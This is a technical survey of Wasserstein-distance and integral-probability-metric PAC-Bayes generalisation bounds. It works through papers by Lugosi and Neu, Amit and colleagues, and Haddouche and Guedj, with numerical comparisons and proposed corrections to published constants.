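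### Convex analysis and a bound in W2

Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, find it unclear whether the W1 bounds decrease with n in general. For predictors in a bounded region of low dimension, the single-example bound does. Round the output to the nearest point of a grid, as Xu and Raginsky do for their own bound. If the grid has N points, the region has diameter D and rounding moves the output by at most r, then I is at most ln N for the rounded output, and the single-example bound is at most

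L·( 2r + D√(ln N / 2n) )

With ten parameters in a ball of radius 1, L = 1, n = 10,000 and r = 0.01, this is 0.13. Because the argument works for any algorithm, however unstable, the result is no better than uniform convergence.

Lugosi and Neu build the factor 1/√n into their theorem. Donsker-Varadhan has the form E_Q[f] ≤ H(Q) + H*(f), where H(Q) is the KL divergence from P and H*, the convex conjugate of H, is the log exponential moment. They keep the form but allow other choices of H, provided that H is strongly convex. This means that H lies above each of its tangents by at least α/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, for some norm on distributions. If also H(Q̄) = 0, then

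|E_S[Δ_S(Q_S)]| ≤ √( 4B²·E_S[H(Q_S)] / (αn) )

Here B² is the average squared dual norm of the centred loss ℓ(·, z) − R. The dual norm of a function is the most its expectation can change when the distribution moves by one unit.

The proof must bound the conjugate from above at λ times the average centred loss. Lugosi and Neu add the examples one by one, and each addition changes the conjugate by a linear term and a remainder. The linear term contributes nothing positive because, before the i-th example is added, some distribution that attains the conjugate involves only outputs independent of that example, so the centred loss averages zero under it. Strong convexity bounds each remainder by λ²B²/(αn²), so the total after n examples is at most λ²B²/(αn). Choosing the best λ gives the theorem. The Donsker-Varadhan proofs use independence to factor an exponential moment, whereas this proof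 uses it to remove the linear terms and does not require any exponential moment to be finite.

Lugosi and Neu could not show directly that a Wasserstein distance is strongly convex. They instead add Gaussian noise of width γ to draws from both Q and Q̄ and let H(Q) be the KL divergence between the two blurred distributions. It is finite even if Q is a Dirac distribution, and it satisfies

H(Q) ≤ W2(Q, Q̄)²/(2γ²)

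This follows from pairing each point x of Q with a point y of Q̄ according to the best transport plan. The KL divergence between N(x, γ²I) and N(y, γ²I) is ‖x − y‖²/(2γ²). Since KL is convex, the divergence between the blurred distributions is at most the average of these values over the pairs.

Blurring makes demands on the loss, however. Suppose that the centred loss and its directional derivatives of every order are at most β in absolute value. For γ = 1/(2√d) the dual norm is then at most 2β, and the theorem becomes

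|E_S[Δ_S(Q_S)]| ≤ √( 32β²d·E_S[W2(Q_S, Q̄)²] / n )

(The paper prints 8βd where this formula has 32β²d. That cannot be right, because multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies the gap by 100 but the printed bound only by 10.)

With ten parameters, β = 1, n = 10,000 and an average squared distance of 1, the bound is 0.18. Unlike the W1 bounds, it falls with n even if the distance between Q_S and Q̄ does not. The smoothness condition is strict, though. The cosine of a single parameter satisfies it, but the bell curve exp(−x²/2) does not, because its derivatives grow without limit as their order increases (the tenth is −945 at zero). The zero-one loss and networks with piecewise linear units fall much further short of it. Lugosi and Neu conjecture that a more careful analysis could remove the need for infinitely many derivatives.

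### No guarantee for the sample in hand

All of these results bound the generalisation gap averaged over possible training samples. Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* that, unlike PAC-Bayes bounds, these results give no high-probability guarantee, do not depend on the observed sample, and do not allow a free choice of prior.

Markov's inequality requires a non-negative variable, so it does not apply directly to the generalisation gap, which can be negative. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues nevertheless suggest using it to turn their bound on the average gap into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, with an extra factor of 1/δ. In the even-or-odd example, positive and negative gaps cancel in the average, and their bound is zero. The converted bound would then imply that the gap is almost never positive, but it is positive for about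 half of all samples.

Xu and Raginsky give a valid conversion from their average bound to a high-probability bound, but the result is much looser. They show that the gap is at most s in absolute value with probability at least 1 − δ if n is at least (8σ²/s²)(I/δ + ln(2/δ)). For a loss between 0 and 1, I = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the average gap is at most 0.007, but the conversion only guarantees a gap below 0.069 with probability at least 0.95. Lugosi and Neu call high-probability versions of their bounds the most interesting question they leave open. They expect difficulties because Raef Bassily and colleagues showed in 2018 that low mutual information is not enough for sub-Gaussian concentration.

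An average bound also has the same value for every sample, including those on which the algorithm overfits. A learner cannot choose Q by minimising the bound, because Q_i and Q̄ depend on the unknown data distribution.

In the whole-sample bound, a known prior P can replace Q̄. This loosens the bound by a factor of two, because W1(Q_S, Q̄) is on average at most twice W1(Q_S, P). With the same replacement, the single-example bound would lose its convergence rate. For a stable algorithm, Q_i approaches Q̄ as n grows, so its distance from any other P approaches W1(Q̄, P) instead of zero.

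Lugosi and Neu answered their own question in *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023). They treated the examples as rounds of a game in which an imaginary player chooses a distribution over predictors before seeing each example. The resulting W2 bound holds with high probability for any fixed prior and all posteriors at once, but still only for infinitely smooth losses.

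## 2022: the first Wasserstein bounds that hold with high probability

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reserve the term "high probability" for bounds that depend on 1/δ only logarithmically. In 2021 they left such bounds for the Wasserstein distance and total variation to future research. Amit and colleagues posted the first ones on 1 July 2022. Their bounds have the usual PAC-Bayes form: they allow an arbitrary prior and hold for all posteriors simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. They also require an assumption about how the generalisation gap behaves over the whole class of predictors.

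### A change of measure by definition

An integral probability metric is the largest difference between expectations under two distributions over a chosen class F of test functions:

d_F(Q, P) = largest value of |E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| over all f in F

If F contains all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, this is W1. If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, it is total variation. For any f in F, the definition itself implies

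E_Q[f] ≤ E_P[f] + d_F(Q, P)

This is the whole change of measure. It needs no proof, but it requires f to belong to F, and meeting that condition is the difficult part of the method.

Amit and colleagues use McAllester's squared gap, f_S = 2(n − 1)Δ_S². Suppose that a class F, fixed before the data, contains f_S with probability at least 1 − δ/2. On that event, for every Q,

E_Q[f_S] ≤ E_P[f_S] + d_F(Q, P) ≤ ln E_P[e^(f_S)] + d_F(Q, P)

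where the second step is Jensen's inequality. The rest of the proof is the same as for KL. The expectation of e^(f_S(h)) over samples is at most n for each fixed predictor (for n ≥ 8, this follows from Maurer's bound of 2√n), and Markov's inequality uses the other half of δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( (d_F(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

For a loss between 0 and 1, f_S always lies between 0 and 2(n − 1), so if F is the class of all functions in that range, it contains f_S for every sample. But then d_F is 2(n − 1)·TV(Q, P), and the bound is at least √TV(Q, P) for every n. To get a bound that shrinks with n, one must choose a smaller F and know that the gap is small or flat for most samples.

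### Total variation and uniform convergence

Suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ/2, |Δ_S(h)| ≤ u for every predictor h. This is a uniform convergence bound. On that event f_S lies between 0 and 2(n − 1)u², and the template becomes

Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( u²·TV(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) )

When Q = P, only the second term remains, so the bound does not depend on u. When Q and P have no overlap, the bound is slightly worse than u. Amit and colleagues present this interpolation as the main advantage of their bounds, since it gives a classical guarantee in the worst case and a better one when the posterior stays near the prior.

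For binary classification with the zero-one loss, they bound u with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the predictors can label in every possible way. If that dimension is v, then u² is at most a constant times (v + ln(1/δ))/n. Threshold classifiers have v = 1, so this bound covers the task on which Livni and Moran proved that KL bounds fail. However, if the prior gives little probability to the learned threshold, the total variation is close to 1, so the prior does little to tighten the bound, which is then essentially the uniform convergence bound.

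### W1 and the slope of the squared gap

For W1, suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the function Δ_S² has Lipschitz constant at most K. Taking F to be all functions with Lipschitz constant 2(n − 1)K gives

Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( K·W1(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) )

The bound is of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, only if K is of order 1/n.

Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), K is at most 2u·Lip(Δ_S), where Lip(Δ_S) is the Lipschitz constant of the gap. K is therefore of order 1/n if u and Lip(Δ_S) are each of order 1/√n. A loss with Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee this, because R and R_S then also have constant L, and their difference is only guaranteed a constant of at most 2L, which does not shrink as n grows. With u ≤ 1, this gives K ≤ 4L, and the bound in the running example is 3.6 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

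A finite class is the easiest case. Let it have M predictors, and take any two of them, h and h′. The difference Δ_S(h) − Δ_S(h′) is the gap of a new "loss", ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h′, z), which lies within L‖h − h′‖ of zero. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all pairs imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ/4,

|Δ_S(h) − Δ_S(h′)| ≤ L‖h − h′‖·√( 2 ln(4M²/δ)/n )

for every pair. Another δ/4 pays for u = √(ln(8M/δ)/2n). Multiplying the two gives

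K ≤ 2√2·L·ln(4M/δ)/n

which has the required order. The published theorem has a leading constant of 8 where this calculation has 2√2, partly because one of its lemmas gives away a factor of two. The union bound over pairs breaks down for an infinite class, although Haddouche and Guedj (2023), in *Wasserstein PAC-Bayes Learning*, later extended the theory to compact ones.

Take M = 1,000 predictors, L = 1 and W1(Q, P) = 0.1, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 as usual. The published bound is then 0.039. If P is uniform and Q puts all its mass on one predictor, McAllester's KL bound, in the form that Beck and colleagues use, is 0.031. The plain union bound is the smallest of the three, at 0.022, or 0.023 if it must bound the gap in both directions. No choice of Q would bring the published bound below the union bound, because the published bound is 0.025 even at W1 = 0. In general, a bound that contains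 ln(2n/δ) cannot beat a one-sided union bound unless there are more than 2n predictors.

### Gradients and linear regression

If the predictors form a convex set of parameter vectors and the loss is differentiable, the mean value theorem turns a bound on the gradient of Δ_S into a bound on Lip(Δ_S). The gradient of the gap at h is the difference between the expected gradient of the loss and its average over the sample. Amit and colleagues therefore ask for uniform convergence twice, once for losses and once for their gradients. (Their lemma applies the mean value theorem to the loss on each example, which produces a different intermediate point for every example. Applying it once to Δ_S repairs the proof.)

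They then use linear regression as an example. A predictor w guesses ⟨w, x⟩ for an input x with true value y. Let ‖w‖, ‖x‖ and |y| all be at most 1, and let the loss be (⟨w, x⟩ − y)²/4, which lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient is

½·x(⟨w, x⟩ − y)

which is linear in the pair (w, −1). The data enter only through the products of x with x and with y. Once the sample averages of those products are close to their expectations, the gradients are close for every w in the ball, so there is no need for a grid or a union bound. A standard concentration argument (McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the length of the matrix of errors) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

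Lip(Δ_S) ≤ ( 1 + √(2 ln(2/δ)) ) / √n

This is 0.037 in the usual setting, for any number of dimensions. The result depends heavily on the quadratic loss. For a neural network, the gradient is a complicated function of the parameters, and no fixed set of averages controls it everywhere.

### The numerical comparison

In an appendix, Amit and colleagues compare the Wasserstein and KL bounds numerically for narrow priors and for a Dirac prior. With the Dirac prior, the KL bound is necessarily infinite for every other posterior, while the Wasserstein bound stays finite. The KL bound is also looser when the prior is narrow, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported values are for a posterior with the same centre as the prior and ten times its width. The difference in width, rather than any movement of the parameters during learning, makes the KL divergence large.

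For two Gaussians with a common centre, it matters a great deal which one is wider. With ten parameters,

| Widths | KL(Q‖P) | Gap bound from KL, n = 10,000 | W1(Q, P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q ten times as wide as P | 472 | 0.155 | 2.8 × the larger width |
| P ten times as wide as Q | 18 | 0.036 | 2.8 × the larger width |

A learner who uses a KL bound would choose a wider prior or a narrower posterior. A better test would fix the task and use a P and Q chosen to suit each method.

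### Dropping the square and the exponential

Scaling f by a large λ in the Donsker-Varadhan inequality and then dividing by λ reduces the KL term. This doesn't work for an integral probability metric d_F, because scaling every function in F by λ also scales d_F by λ, and dividing by λ restores the original inequality. The factor 2(n − 1) in f_S therefore doesn't reduce the distance term. It only means that the proof must control a demanding exponential moment, which produces the ln n.

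This suggests a simpler argument, which is not in the paper. Apply duality to the gap itself:

Δ_S(Q) ≤ Δ_S(P) + Lip(Δ_S)·W1(Q, P)

The first term on the right is the gap averaged over the prior. Since P is fixed in advance, the average loss E_P[ℓ(h, z)] is just another fixed function of the example with values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality applies to it exactly as it does to a single predictor. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

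Δ_S(Q) ≤ Lip(Δ_S)·W1(Q, P) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) )

Lip(Δ_S) is still random here, and it cannot be computed from the sample because Δ_S includes the unknown expected risk. A usable guarantee therefore needs a separate bound on Lip(Δ_S). For a finite class, the bound over pairs provides one, with δ/2 for each term. The table compares the results when the prior is uniform and Q is a single predictor. The two KL and union-bound rows do not depend on W1.

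| Bound | M = 1,000, W1 = 0.1 | M = 10²⁰, W1 = 0.1 | M = 10²⁰, W1 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amit and colleagues, constant 8 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| The same with constant 2√2 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| McAllester, KL | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Union bound | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Duality for Δ_S and Hoeffding | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.015 |

The linear bound is the smallest in every column. That isn't an accident of the numbers. With K = 2u·Lip(Δ_S), the distance term in the squared version is

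√( 2u·Lip(Δ_S)·W1(Q, P) )

which is √2 times the geometric mean of u and Lip(Δ_S)·W1(Q, P), so it always exceeds the smaller of the two. If u is smaller, uniform convergence alone already bounds the gap by u. If the other one is smaller, the linear bound has the better distance term. Squaring the gap was essential for McAllester, who needed to avoid choosing λ, but there is no λ to choose here.

The same shortcut works for total variation. If |Δ_S| ≤ u everywhere, then Δ_S(Q) is at most 2u·TV(Q, P) plus the Hoeffding term. The term 2u·TV(Q, P) is smaller than u√TV(Q, P) when TV(Q, P) is below 1/4.

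In the regression example, let P be a Dirac distribution at parameters trained on separate data, and let Q be a Dirac distribution at the final parameters. If the two are a distance r > 0 apart, their KL divergence is infinite, but the linear bound on the gap is about 0.037r + 0.014. Uniform convergence over the whole ball gives about 0.041, so the linear bound is smaller when r is below about 0.7.

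Matching the 0.050 from KL is harder in the running example, where W1(Q, P) is about 3.2 and Lip(Δ_S) would have to be about 0.012. Even at one fixed point, the gradient of the gap can have a typical length of L/√n = 0.01, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest such length over the whole ten-dimensional space.

### Small gaps with steep slopes

The only difficult part of the linear argument is bounding Lip(Δ_S). Uniform convergence of the gap does not bound it, as the following loss with a single parameter h between 0 and 1 shows. The interval is divided into pieces, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. An example z is an infinite sequence of independent fair signs (±1), one per piece. On the k-th piece, the loss is 1/2 plus the k-th sign of z times the distance from h to the nearer end of the piece.

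This loss has Lipschitz constant 1, and its expected value is 1/2 for every h. The largest gap between expected and empirical risk over all h shrinks like 1/√n. But there are infinitely many pieces, so with probability 1 there is a piece on which all n examples have the same sign. On that piece the empirical risk has slope 1 or −1, while the expected risk is flat. So Lip(Δ_S) = 1 for every sample size, and the linear bound never gets below W1(Q, P). The squared version shrinks, but only like n^(−1/4), while uniform convergence alone gives n^(−1/2).

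With 10,000 examples, the steep pieces are so short that they have a negligible effect on the average gap under any sensible posterior. They still raise the Lipschitz constant, because it is a supremum over all pairs of points, however close together. The constant is therefore a very pessimistic summary of the gap, but it is the only one that W1 duality can use for an arbitrary Q.

### What the new inequality gives up

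The new inequality does not allow the free choice of f that the Donsker-Varadhan step does, and with W1 the loss must also vary smoothly with the parameters. A classifier's zero-one loss jumps as the parameters change, so it does not meet this smoothness condition on a continuous parameter space.

The change of measure now also uses part of the failure probability δ. Whether f_S belongs to F depends on the sample, so half of δ covers the event that it does not, which barely changes the bound numerically.

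Both useful properties of the prior side survive. It does not involve Q, and one can still bound it one predictor at a time.

But controlling the prior side is no longer enough, because the distance is now multiplied by a random quantity, such as u or Lip(Δ_S), that is a supremum over the class. Bounding this multiplier requires uniform convergence, which averaging over P was supposed to avoid.

Seldin's tables of odd and even birthdays show how much this can matter. Let P be uniform over the tables and let Q be uniform over the half in which one particular student's answer is "even". The KL divergence is ln 2, and the KL bound on the gap is 0.021 at n = 10,000. The total variation is 1/2, and u is at least 1/4 for every n because some table always has a gap of at least 1/4. The total-variation bound is therefore at least 0.18 however much data there is, even though Q fixes only one student's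 answer.

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on uniform convergence, and they leave open whether useful bounds of this kind exist without it. They say they aim only to reinforce classical bounds so that they suit "algorithms that use a large hypothesis space". The average bounds of the same year had the same problem. Lugosi and Neu note that on a bounded region their W2 bound gives about the same result as a direct uniform convergence argument, and they do not know whether extra structure in the loss could remove the bound's dependence on the dimension.

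A bound that holds for all posteriors at once cannot replace the worst slope with an average slope under P, even though these proofs handle averages under P well. The learner chooses Q after seeing the sample, and may move Q's mass to the places where the gap increases fastest.

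## Early 2023: a change-of-measure inequality valid only for the generalisation gap

Amit and colleagues had explicit W1 bounds only for finite classes and linear regression. In April 2023 Haddouche and Guedj extended the theory to any bounded set of parameter vectors by ignoring how the generalisation gap changes over very short distances, where it can stay steep however large the sample is.

They write that no tool for the Wasserstein distance is as powerful as the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. Their replacement, which they call a "probabilistic surrogate", applies to only one function, the scaled gap λΔ_S, and holds only with high probability over the sample.

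### A gap that is nearly Lipschitz

Let the predictors be vectors of length at most R in d dimensions, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant L. A standard volume argument shows that N = (1 + 2R/ε)^d centres are enough for every predictor to lie within ε of one of them.

The earlier argument for finite classes applies to the centres. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every ordered pair of centres h and h′, a distance r apart, satisfies

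Δ_S(h) − Δ_S(h′) ≤ L·s·r, with s = √( 2 ln(2N²/δ)/n )

(The loss difference between two such centres lies between −Lr and Lr, a range of 2Lr. The published proof applies Hoeffding's inequality with a range of Lr, which makes s half as large. The formulas below have the correct constant.)

For two arbitrary predictors, move each one to its nearest centre. Δ_S has Lipschitz constant at most 2L, so the two moves together change the difference by at most 4Lε, and they lengthen r by at most 2ε. Hence, for all h and h′ in the ball,

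Δ_S(h) − Δ_S(h′) ≤ Ls·‖h − h′‖ + 4Lε + 2Lsε

Now multiply by a λ no larger than 1/(Ls). The result is

λΔ_S(h) − λΔ_S(h′) ≤ ‖h − h′‖ + ε′, with ε′ = 4λLε + 2ε

Without ε′, this would be the condition for Lipschitz constant 1. In the earlier example of a loss on infinitely many ever-shorter pieces, ε′ covers the short, steep pieces that kept the Lipschitz constant of the gap at 1. With ε = 1/n, the remaining slope shrinks like √(ln n/n).

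### Duality with another cost

Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality does not apply directly, because ‖h − h′‖ + ε′ is not a distance (it equals ε′ when h = h′). Haddouche and Guedj use the general form of Kantorovich duality, which allows almost any cost c(h, h′) for moving mass from one point to another. It equates the least average cost of transport between Q and P with the largest value of E_Q[ψ] − E_P[φ] over all pairs of functions that satisfy ψ(h) − φ(h′) ≤ c(h, h′) everywhere. For the cost ‖h − h′‖ + ε′, the least average is W1(Q, P) + ε′. Choosing λΔ_S for both ψ and φ gives the surrogate:

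E_Q[λΔ_S] ≤ E_P[λΔ_S] + W1(Q, P) + ε′

This uses only the easy half of duality. One could equally well average the near-Lipschitz inequality over the best transport plan.

Jensen's inequality bounds E_P[λΔ_S] by the log exponential moment, and the rest follows the proof of the linear KL bound, with the other δ/2 for Markov's inequality. (The printed proof bounds the expected exponential moment by λ²/2n, where Hoeffding's lemma gives exp(λ²/8n).) Dividing by λ gives the Catoni-type theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

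Δ_S(Q) ≤ ( W1(Q, P) + 2ε + ln(2/δ) )/λ + λ/(8n) + 4Lε

for any λ fixed in advance that satisfies

λ ≤ (1/L)·√( n / (4d ln(1 + 2R/ε) + 2 ln(2/δ)) )

The published version has λ/(2n) as its second term and a cap on λ twice as large.

### The cap on λ

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality allows any λ, and the best value for its PAC-Bayes bounds in the running example is about 1,890. The number of parameters, d, affects these bounds only through KL(Q‖P). In the Wasserstein bound, d enters through the cap on λ, which is needed because a larger λ would make λΔ_S too steep for the surrogate.

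With L = R = 1, d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the cap on λ is 6.7. At that value, the term ln(2/δ)/λ alone is 0.55, and the whole bound is 0.59 even when Q = P. The square-root form of Maurer's bound is 0.020 in the same case.

Most of that 0.59 comes from the unit of length. Multiply all parameters by 100. The Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of 100, while R, ε, W1 and the cap on λ all rise by the same factor. The terms W1/λ and 4Lε do not change, but ln(2/δ)/λ becomes 100 times smaller. The learner may therefore pick, before seeing the data, the unit that puts the cap at √(8n ln(2/δ)), about 543 in this example. In the original units the theorem then becomes

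Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( ln(2/δ)/(2n) ) + Ls·(W1(Q, P) + 2ε) + 4Lε

This form, which is not in the paper, comes from applying duality to the gap itself and Hoeffding's inequality to the prior, with Ls in place of the exact Lipschitz constant of Δ_S. Haddouche and Guedj come close to it in their conclusion, where they observe that because the surrogate contains the plain average of f_S under P, sharper concentration bounds than the exponential moment might be available.

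They also stress repeatedly that a small Lipschitz constant offsets the effect of dimension. Because of rescaling, though, only a small product L·W1 helps.

### The McAllester-type bound

The second theorem uses the squared gap, as Amit and colleagues did, and a covering radius of 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

|Δ_S(Q)| ≤ √( 2L(2L + 1)·(2d/n)·ln(3(1 + 2Rn)/δ)·(W1(Q, P) + ε_n) + ln(3n/δ)/n )

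ε_n = (4/ln(3/δ))·( 2 + √( (ln(3/δ) + 2d ln(1 + 2Rn))/(2n) ) )

The correction to Hoeffding's range does not change these constants, because a later step in the proof replaces 1/(2n) with 1/n. The distance term increases from order √(W1/n) for finite classes to order √(d·W1·ln n/n), which Haddouche and Guedj attribute to the class being uncountable.

At W1 = 0, the theorem gives 0.59 for the same values of L, R, d, n and δ. Almost all of this comes from ε_n, which is 2.05 and approaches 8/ln(3/δ) ≈ 1.95 as n grows. A covering error should vanish as the covering becomes finer. Replacing a predictor with its nearest centre changes Δ_S² by at most a multiple of 1/n times the largest gap in the class. The proof drops the largest-gap factor, which is about 0.1 here, and then replaces ln(3N²/δ) with the much smaller ln(3/δ) in a denominator. Keeping the dropped factor brings ε_n below 0.005. A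 covering radius of 1/n² would also make ε_n vanish, and would only about double the logarithm.

The table compares the published theorems with their repaired versions for L = R = 1 and d = 10. The last three rows use ε = 1/n.

| Bound on the gap | W1 = 0 | W1 = 0.1 | W1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni-type, corrected constants, ε = 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| McAllester-type, as printed | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
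| McAllester-type, tighter constants and vanishing ε_n | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| Catoni-type, best unit of length | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.21 |
| Uniform convergence over the ball | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

The bound in the last row comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound to the N centres, then adding 2Lε. It needs neither a prior nor a change of measure, and it is tighter than the bounds from both published theorems at every distance. The repaired Catoni-type bound is tighter still only when W1 is below about 0.29.

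### Gaussian distributions and unbounded losses

A Gaussian puts some mass outside any ball, so the theorems above exclude the usual PAC-Bayes priors and posteriors. Haddouche and Guedj therefore move each predictor that lies outside the ball to the nearest point on its surface. They consider Gaussians whose means have length at most M and whose variances in every direction lie between two positive numbers, α and β. A radius R of order √(d ln d) or √(ln n), whichever is larger, leaves so little mass outside the ball that the extra error terms are of order 1/n.

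In the running example, their conditions require a radius of about 13.8, which gives a bound of 1.03 on the gap, more than the largest possible gap. With the repairs described above, the bound falls to about 0.75. Uniform convergence over the same ball gives 0.080, and KL gives 0.050.

The Gaussian theorem also excludes Dirac distributions, since the radius R grows without limit as α goes to zero. This growth is an artefact of a crude tail estimate. A Gaussian with smaller variances stays closer to its mean, so β alone could determine R.

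The loss need not be bounded over all predictors either. Suppose it has Lipschitz constant L everywhere and the loss of the zero vector is at most D on every example. Within the ball the loss is then at most D + LR, so one can divide the loss by D + LR, apply the theorem and multiply the resulting bound by D + LR. Outside the ball, the loss grows at most linearly, while the Gaussian tail shrinks much faster. Haddouche and Guedj also treat convex losses that have Lipschitz gradients but need not be Lipschitz themselves, with a heavier dependence on dimension.

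They present these as the first PAC-Bayes bounds to use geometric properties of the loss for unbounded and heavy-tailed losses. The term "heavy-tailed" is too strong, because the loss of each fixed predictor h is bounded by D + L‖h‖ on every example, so the assumption excludes heavy-tailed noise in the data.

Because R multiplies the loss, the bound now grows faster with the dimension d. Up to logarithms, the distance term is of order √(L·d^(3/2)·W1/n). The exponent 3/2 drops to 1 only in what the paper calls the asymptotic regime, where d ln d < ln n, or equivalently n > d^d. With ten parameters, this requires more than ten billion examples, and with a hundred, more than 10²⁰⁰.

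### The Gibbs posterior as a prior

Haddouche and Guedj wanted to use the Wasserstein distance not just as another complexity term, but to obtain a guarantee that improves as the optimiser approaches its goal and that can be stated before training. The usual PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the trained posterior has moved from the prior, which in practice is often where training started. A good optimiser may have to move far from the prior, which makes these bounds worse.

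The goal is the Gibbs posterior Q*, which reweights the prior by exp(−(λ/2L)·R_S). It depends on the sample, so it cannot be used as P in any of the theorems so far. Differential privacy gets around this. A randomised procedure is differentially private if replacing one training example can raise the probability of any set of outputs from p to at most e^a·p + b, where a and b are small. The output then contains little information about the sample. Treating the output as independent of the sample multiplies the failure probability by some e^k and adds a small amount, so ln(1/δ) in the bound grows by roughly k. For the Gibbs posterior, k is of order ln n.

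Dziugaite and Roy introduced this method for KL bounds with bounded losses in 2018. Haddouche and Guedj extend it to convex Lipschitz losses, using a result by Minami and colleagues on the privacy of Gibbs posteriors.

Their proof is incomplete because the privacy result concerns a single predictor drawn from the Gibbs posterior, but the proof uses the whole distribution as a prior. The distribution can reveal far more about the sample than one draw from it. For fixed L and D, the conclusion still holds up to logarithmic factors, because uniform convergence over the ball bounds the average generalisation gap under any distribution on the ball, including one chosen after seeing the data.

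### Bures-Wasserstein gradient descent

Q* has an explicit density but is hard to sample from. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family, here the Gaussian Q̂ that minimises KL(Q‖Q*). This divergence is usually not convex in the mean and covariance matrix, so it is hard to prove that an optimiser will find the minimum.

Lambert, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Variational inference via Wasserstein gradient flows*, measure distances between Gaussians with W2 instead. This gives a curved space, called the Bures-Wasserstein space, on which W2 has a closed form. If Q* has density proportional to e^(−V) with V convex, then KL(Q‖Q*) is convex along the shortest paths of that space, and gradient descent in this geometry finds Q̂. Their stochastic version takes the following step from N(m, Σ) with step size η.

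1. Draw one predictor X from N(m, Σ).
2. Replace m with m − η∇V(X).
3. Set A = I − η(∇²V(X) − Σ⁻¹), where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives, and replace Σ with AΣA.
4. Reduce any eigenvalue of Σ above 1/α to 1/α.

Step 3 narrows the Gaussian in directions where V curves sharply and widens it in directions where V is flat. At Q̂, ∇V averages to zero and ∇²V averages to Σ⁻¹, so steps 2 and 3 make no first-order change on average. Haddouche and Guedj add a step that keeps m inside a fixed ball.

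If the curvature of V lies between α and 1 in every direction, η is at most α²/60 and the initial covariance is within suitable limits, then after k steps

E[W2(Q_k, Q̂)²] ≤ e^(−αkη)·W2(Q_0, Q̂)² + 36dη/α²

The first term shrinks geometrically. The second is a floor set by the step size, because each step relies on a single random draw. For d = 10, α = 0.1 and a starting distance of 3, Markov's inequality guarantees W2 ≤ 1 with 95% probability after about 85 million steps, each of which requires the second derivatives of V. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may do much better in practice.

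*Stochastic variance-reduced Gaussian variational inference on the Bures-Wasserstein manifold* (2024) reduces the noise in the algorithm's steps and reports that this makes the run much more stable and the final Gaussian more accurate. *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (2026) gives the first guarantees for the original algorithm that hold at all steps simultaneously.

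Haddouche and Guedj turn the convergence result into a generalisation bound with two short inequalities. W1 is at most W2, and the triangle inequality gives

W1(Q_k, Q*) ≤ W1(Q_k, Q̂) + W1(Q̂, Q*)

The first term on the right is the optimisation error, which the theorem of Lambert and colleagues controls. The second is the error of approximating Q* by a Gaussian. After enough steps, for n > d^d and up to logarithms, the generalisation gap of Q_k is with high probability at most of order

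√( (L·d/n)·(1 + W1(Q̂, Q*)) + (1 + L²)·ln(1/δ)/n )

The starting point no longer appears in the bound, as intended. But the 1 next to W1(Q̂, Q*) is the term ε_n again, and it keeps the distance term from falling below order √(d/n). For fixed L and D, uniform convergence gives the same rate up to logarithms for every Gaussian in the class, without running the algorithm. With ε_n at about 2, as in the McAllester-type theorem, reducing W1 from 3 to 0 improves the bound by a factor of only 1.6.

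The assumptions also restrict how much Q* can learn. They limit the weight λ/2L on the empirical risk to at most 1, whereas the best weight in a PAC-Bayes bound grows at least like √n. If v is the largest variance of the prior, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality for Gaussians implies that KL(Q*‖P) is at most L²v/2, however large the sample. With L = v = 1 that is one half, compared with 41.6 for the trained posterior of the running example. (The printed assumptions also take v ≤ 1, which gives V a curvature of at least 1 from the prior alone and contradicts the upper limit of 1 unless the loss adds no curvature. Rescaling the parameters removes the contradiction.)

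### What KL could not provide

Haddouche and Guedj avoid KL here for two reasons. KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so one cannot split KL(Q_k‖Q*) into an optimisation error and an approximation error. They also know of no variational algorithm that provably decreases KL(Q_k‖Q*). Haddouche (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Learning From an Optimisation Perspective*, repeats both points and adds the problem of Dirac distributions.

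The triangle inequality is a real convenience, and W1 supplies it for free. The second reason is weaker. Lambert and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely small steps, the difference between KL(Q_t‖Q*) and its minimum KL(Q̂‖Q*) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2αt), where t is the running time. For finite steps, their W2 theorem is enough. Since Q̂ minimises the divergence among Gaussians, moving a short distance away from it raises the divergence only to second order. All the covariance matrices keep their eigenvalues between α/9 and 1/α, and a direct calculation then gives

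KL(Q_k‖Q*) ≤ KL(Q̂‖Q*) + C·W2(Q_k, Q̂)²

where C depends only on α. Neither paper states this inequality, but it converts the W2 guarantee into a KL guarantee. Dirac distributions do not come up here, because every iterate is a Gaussian with positive variance in every direction.

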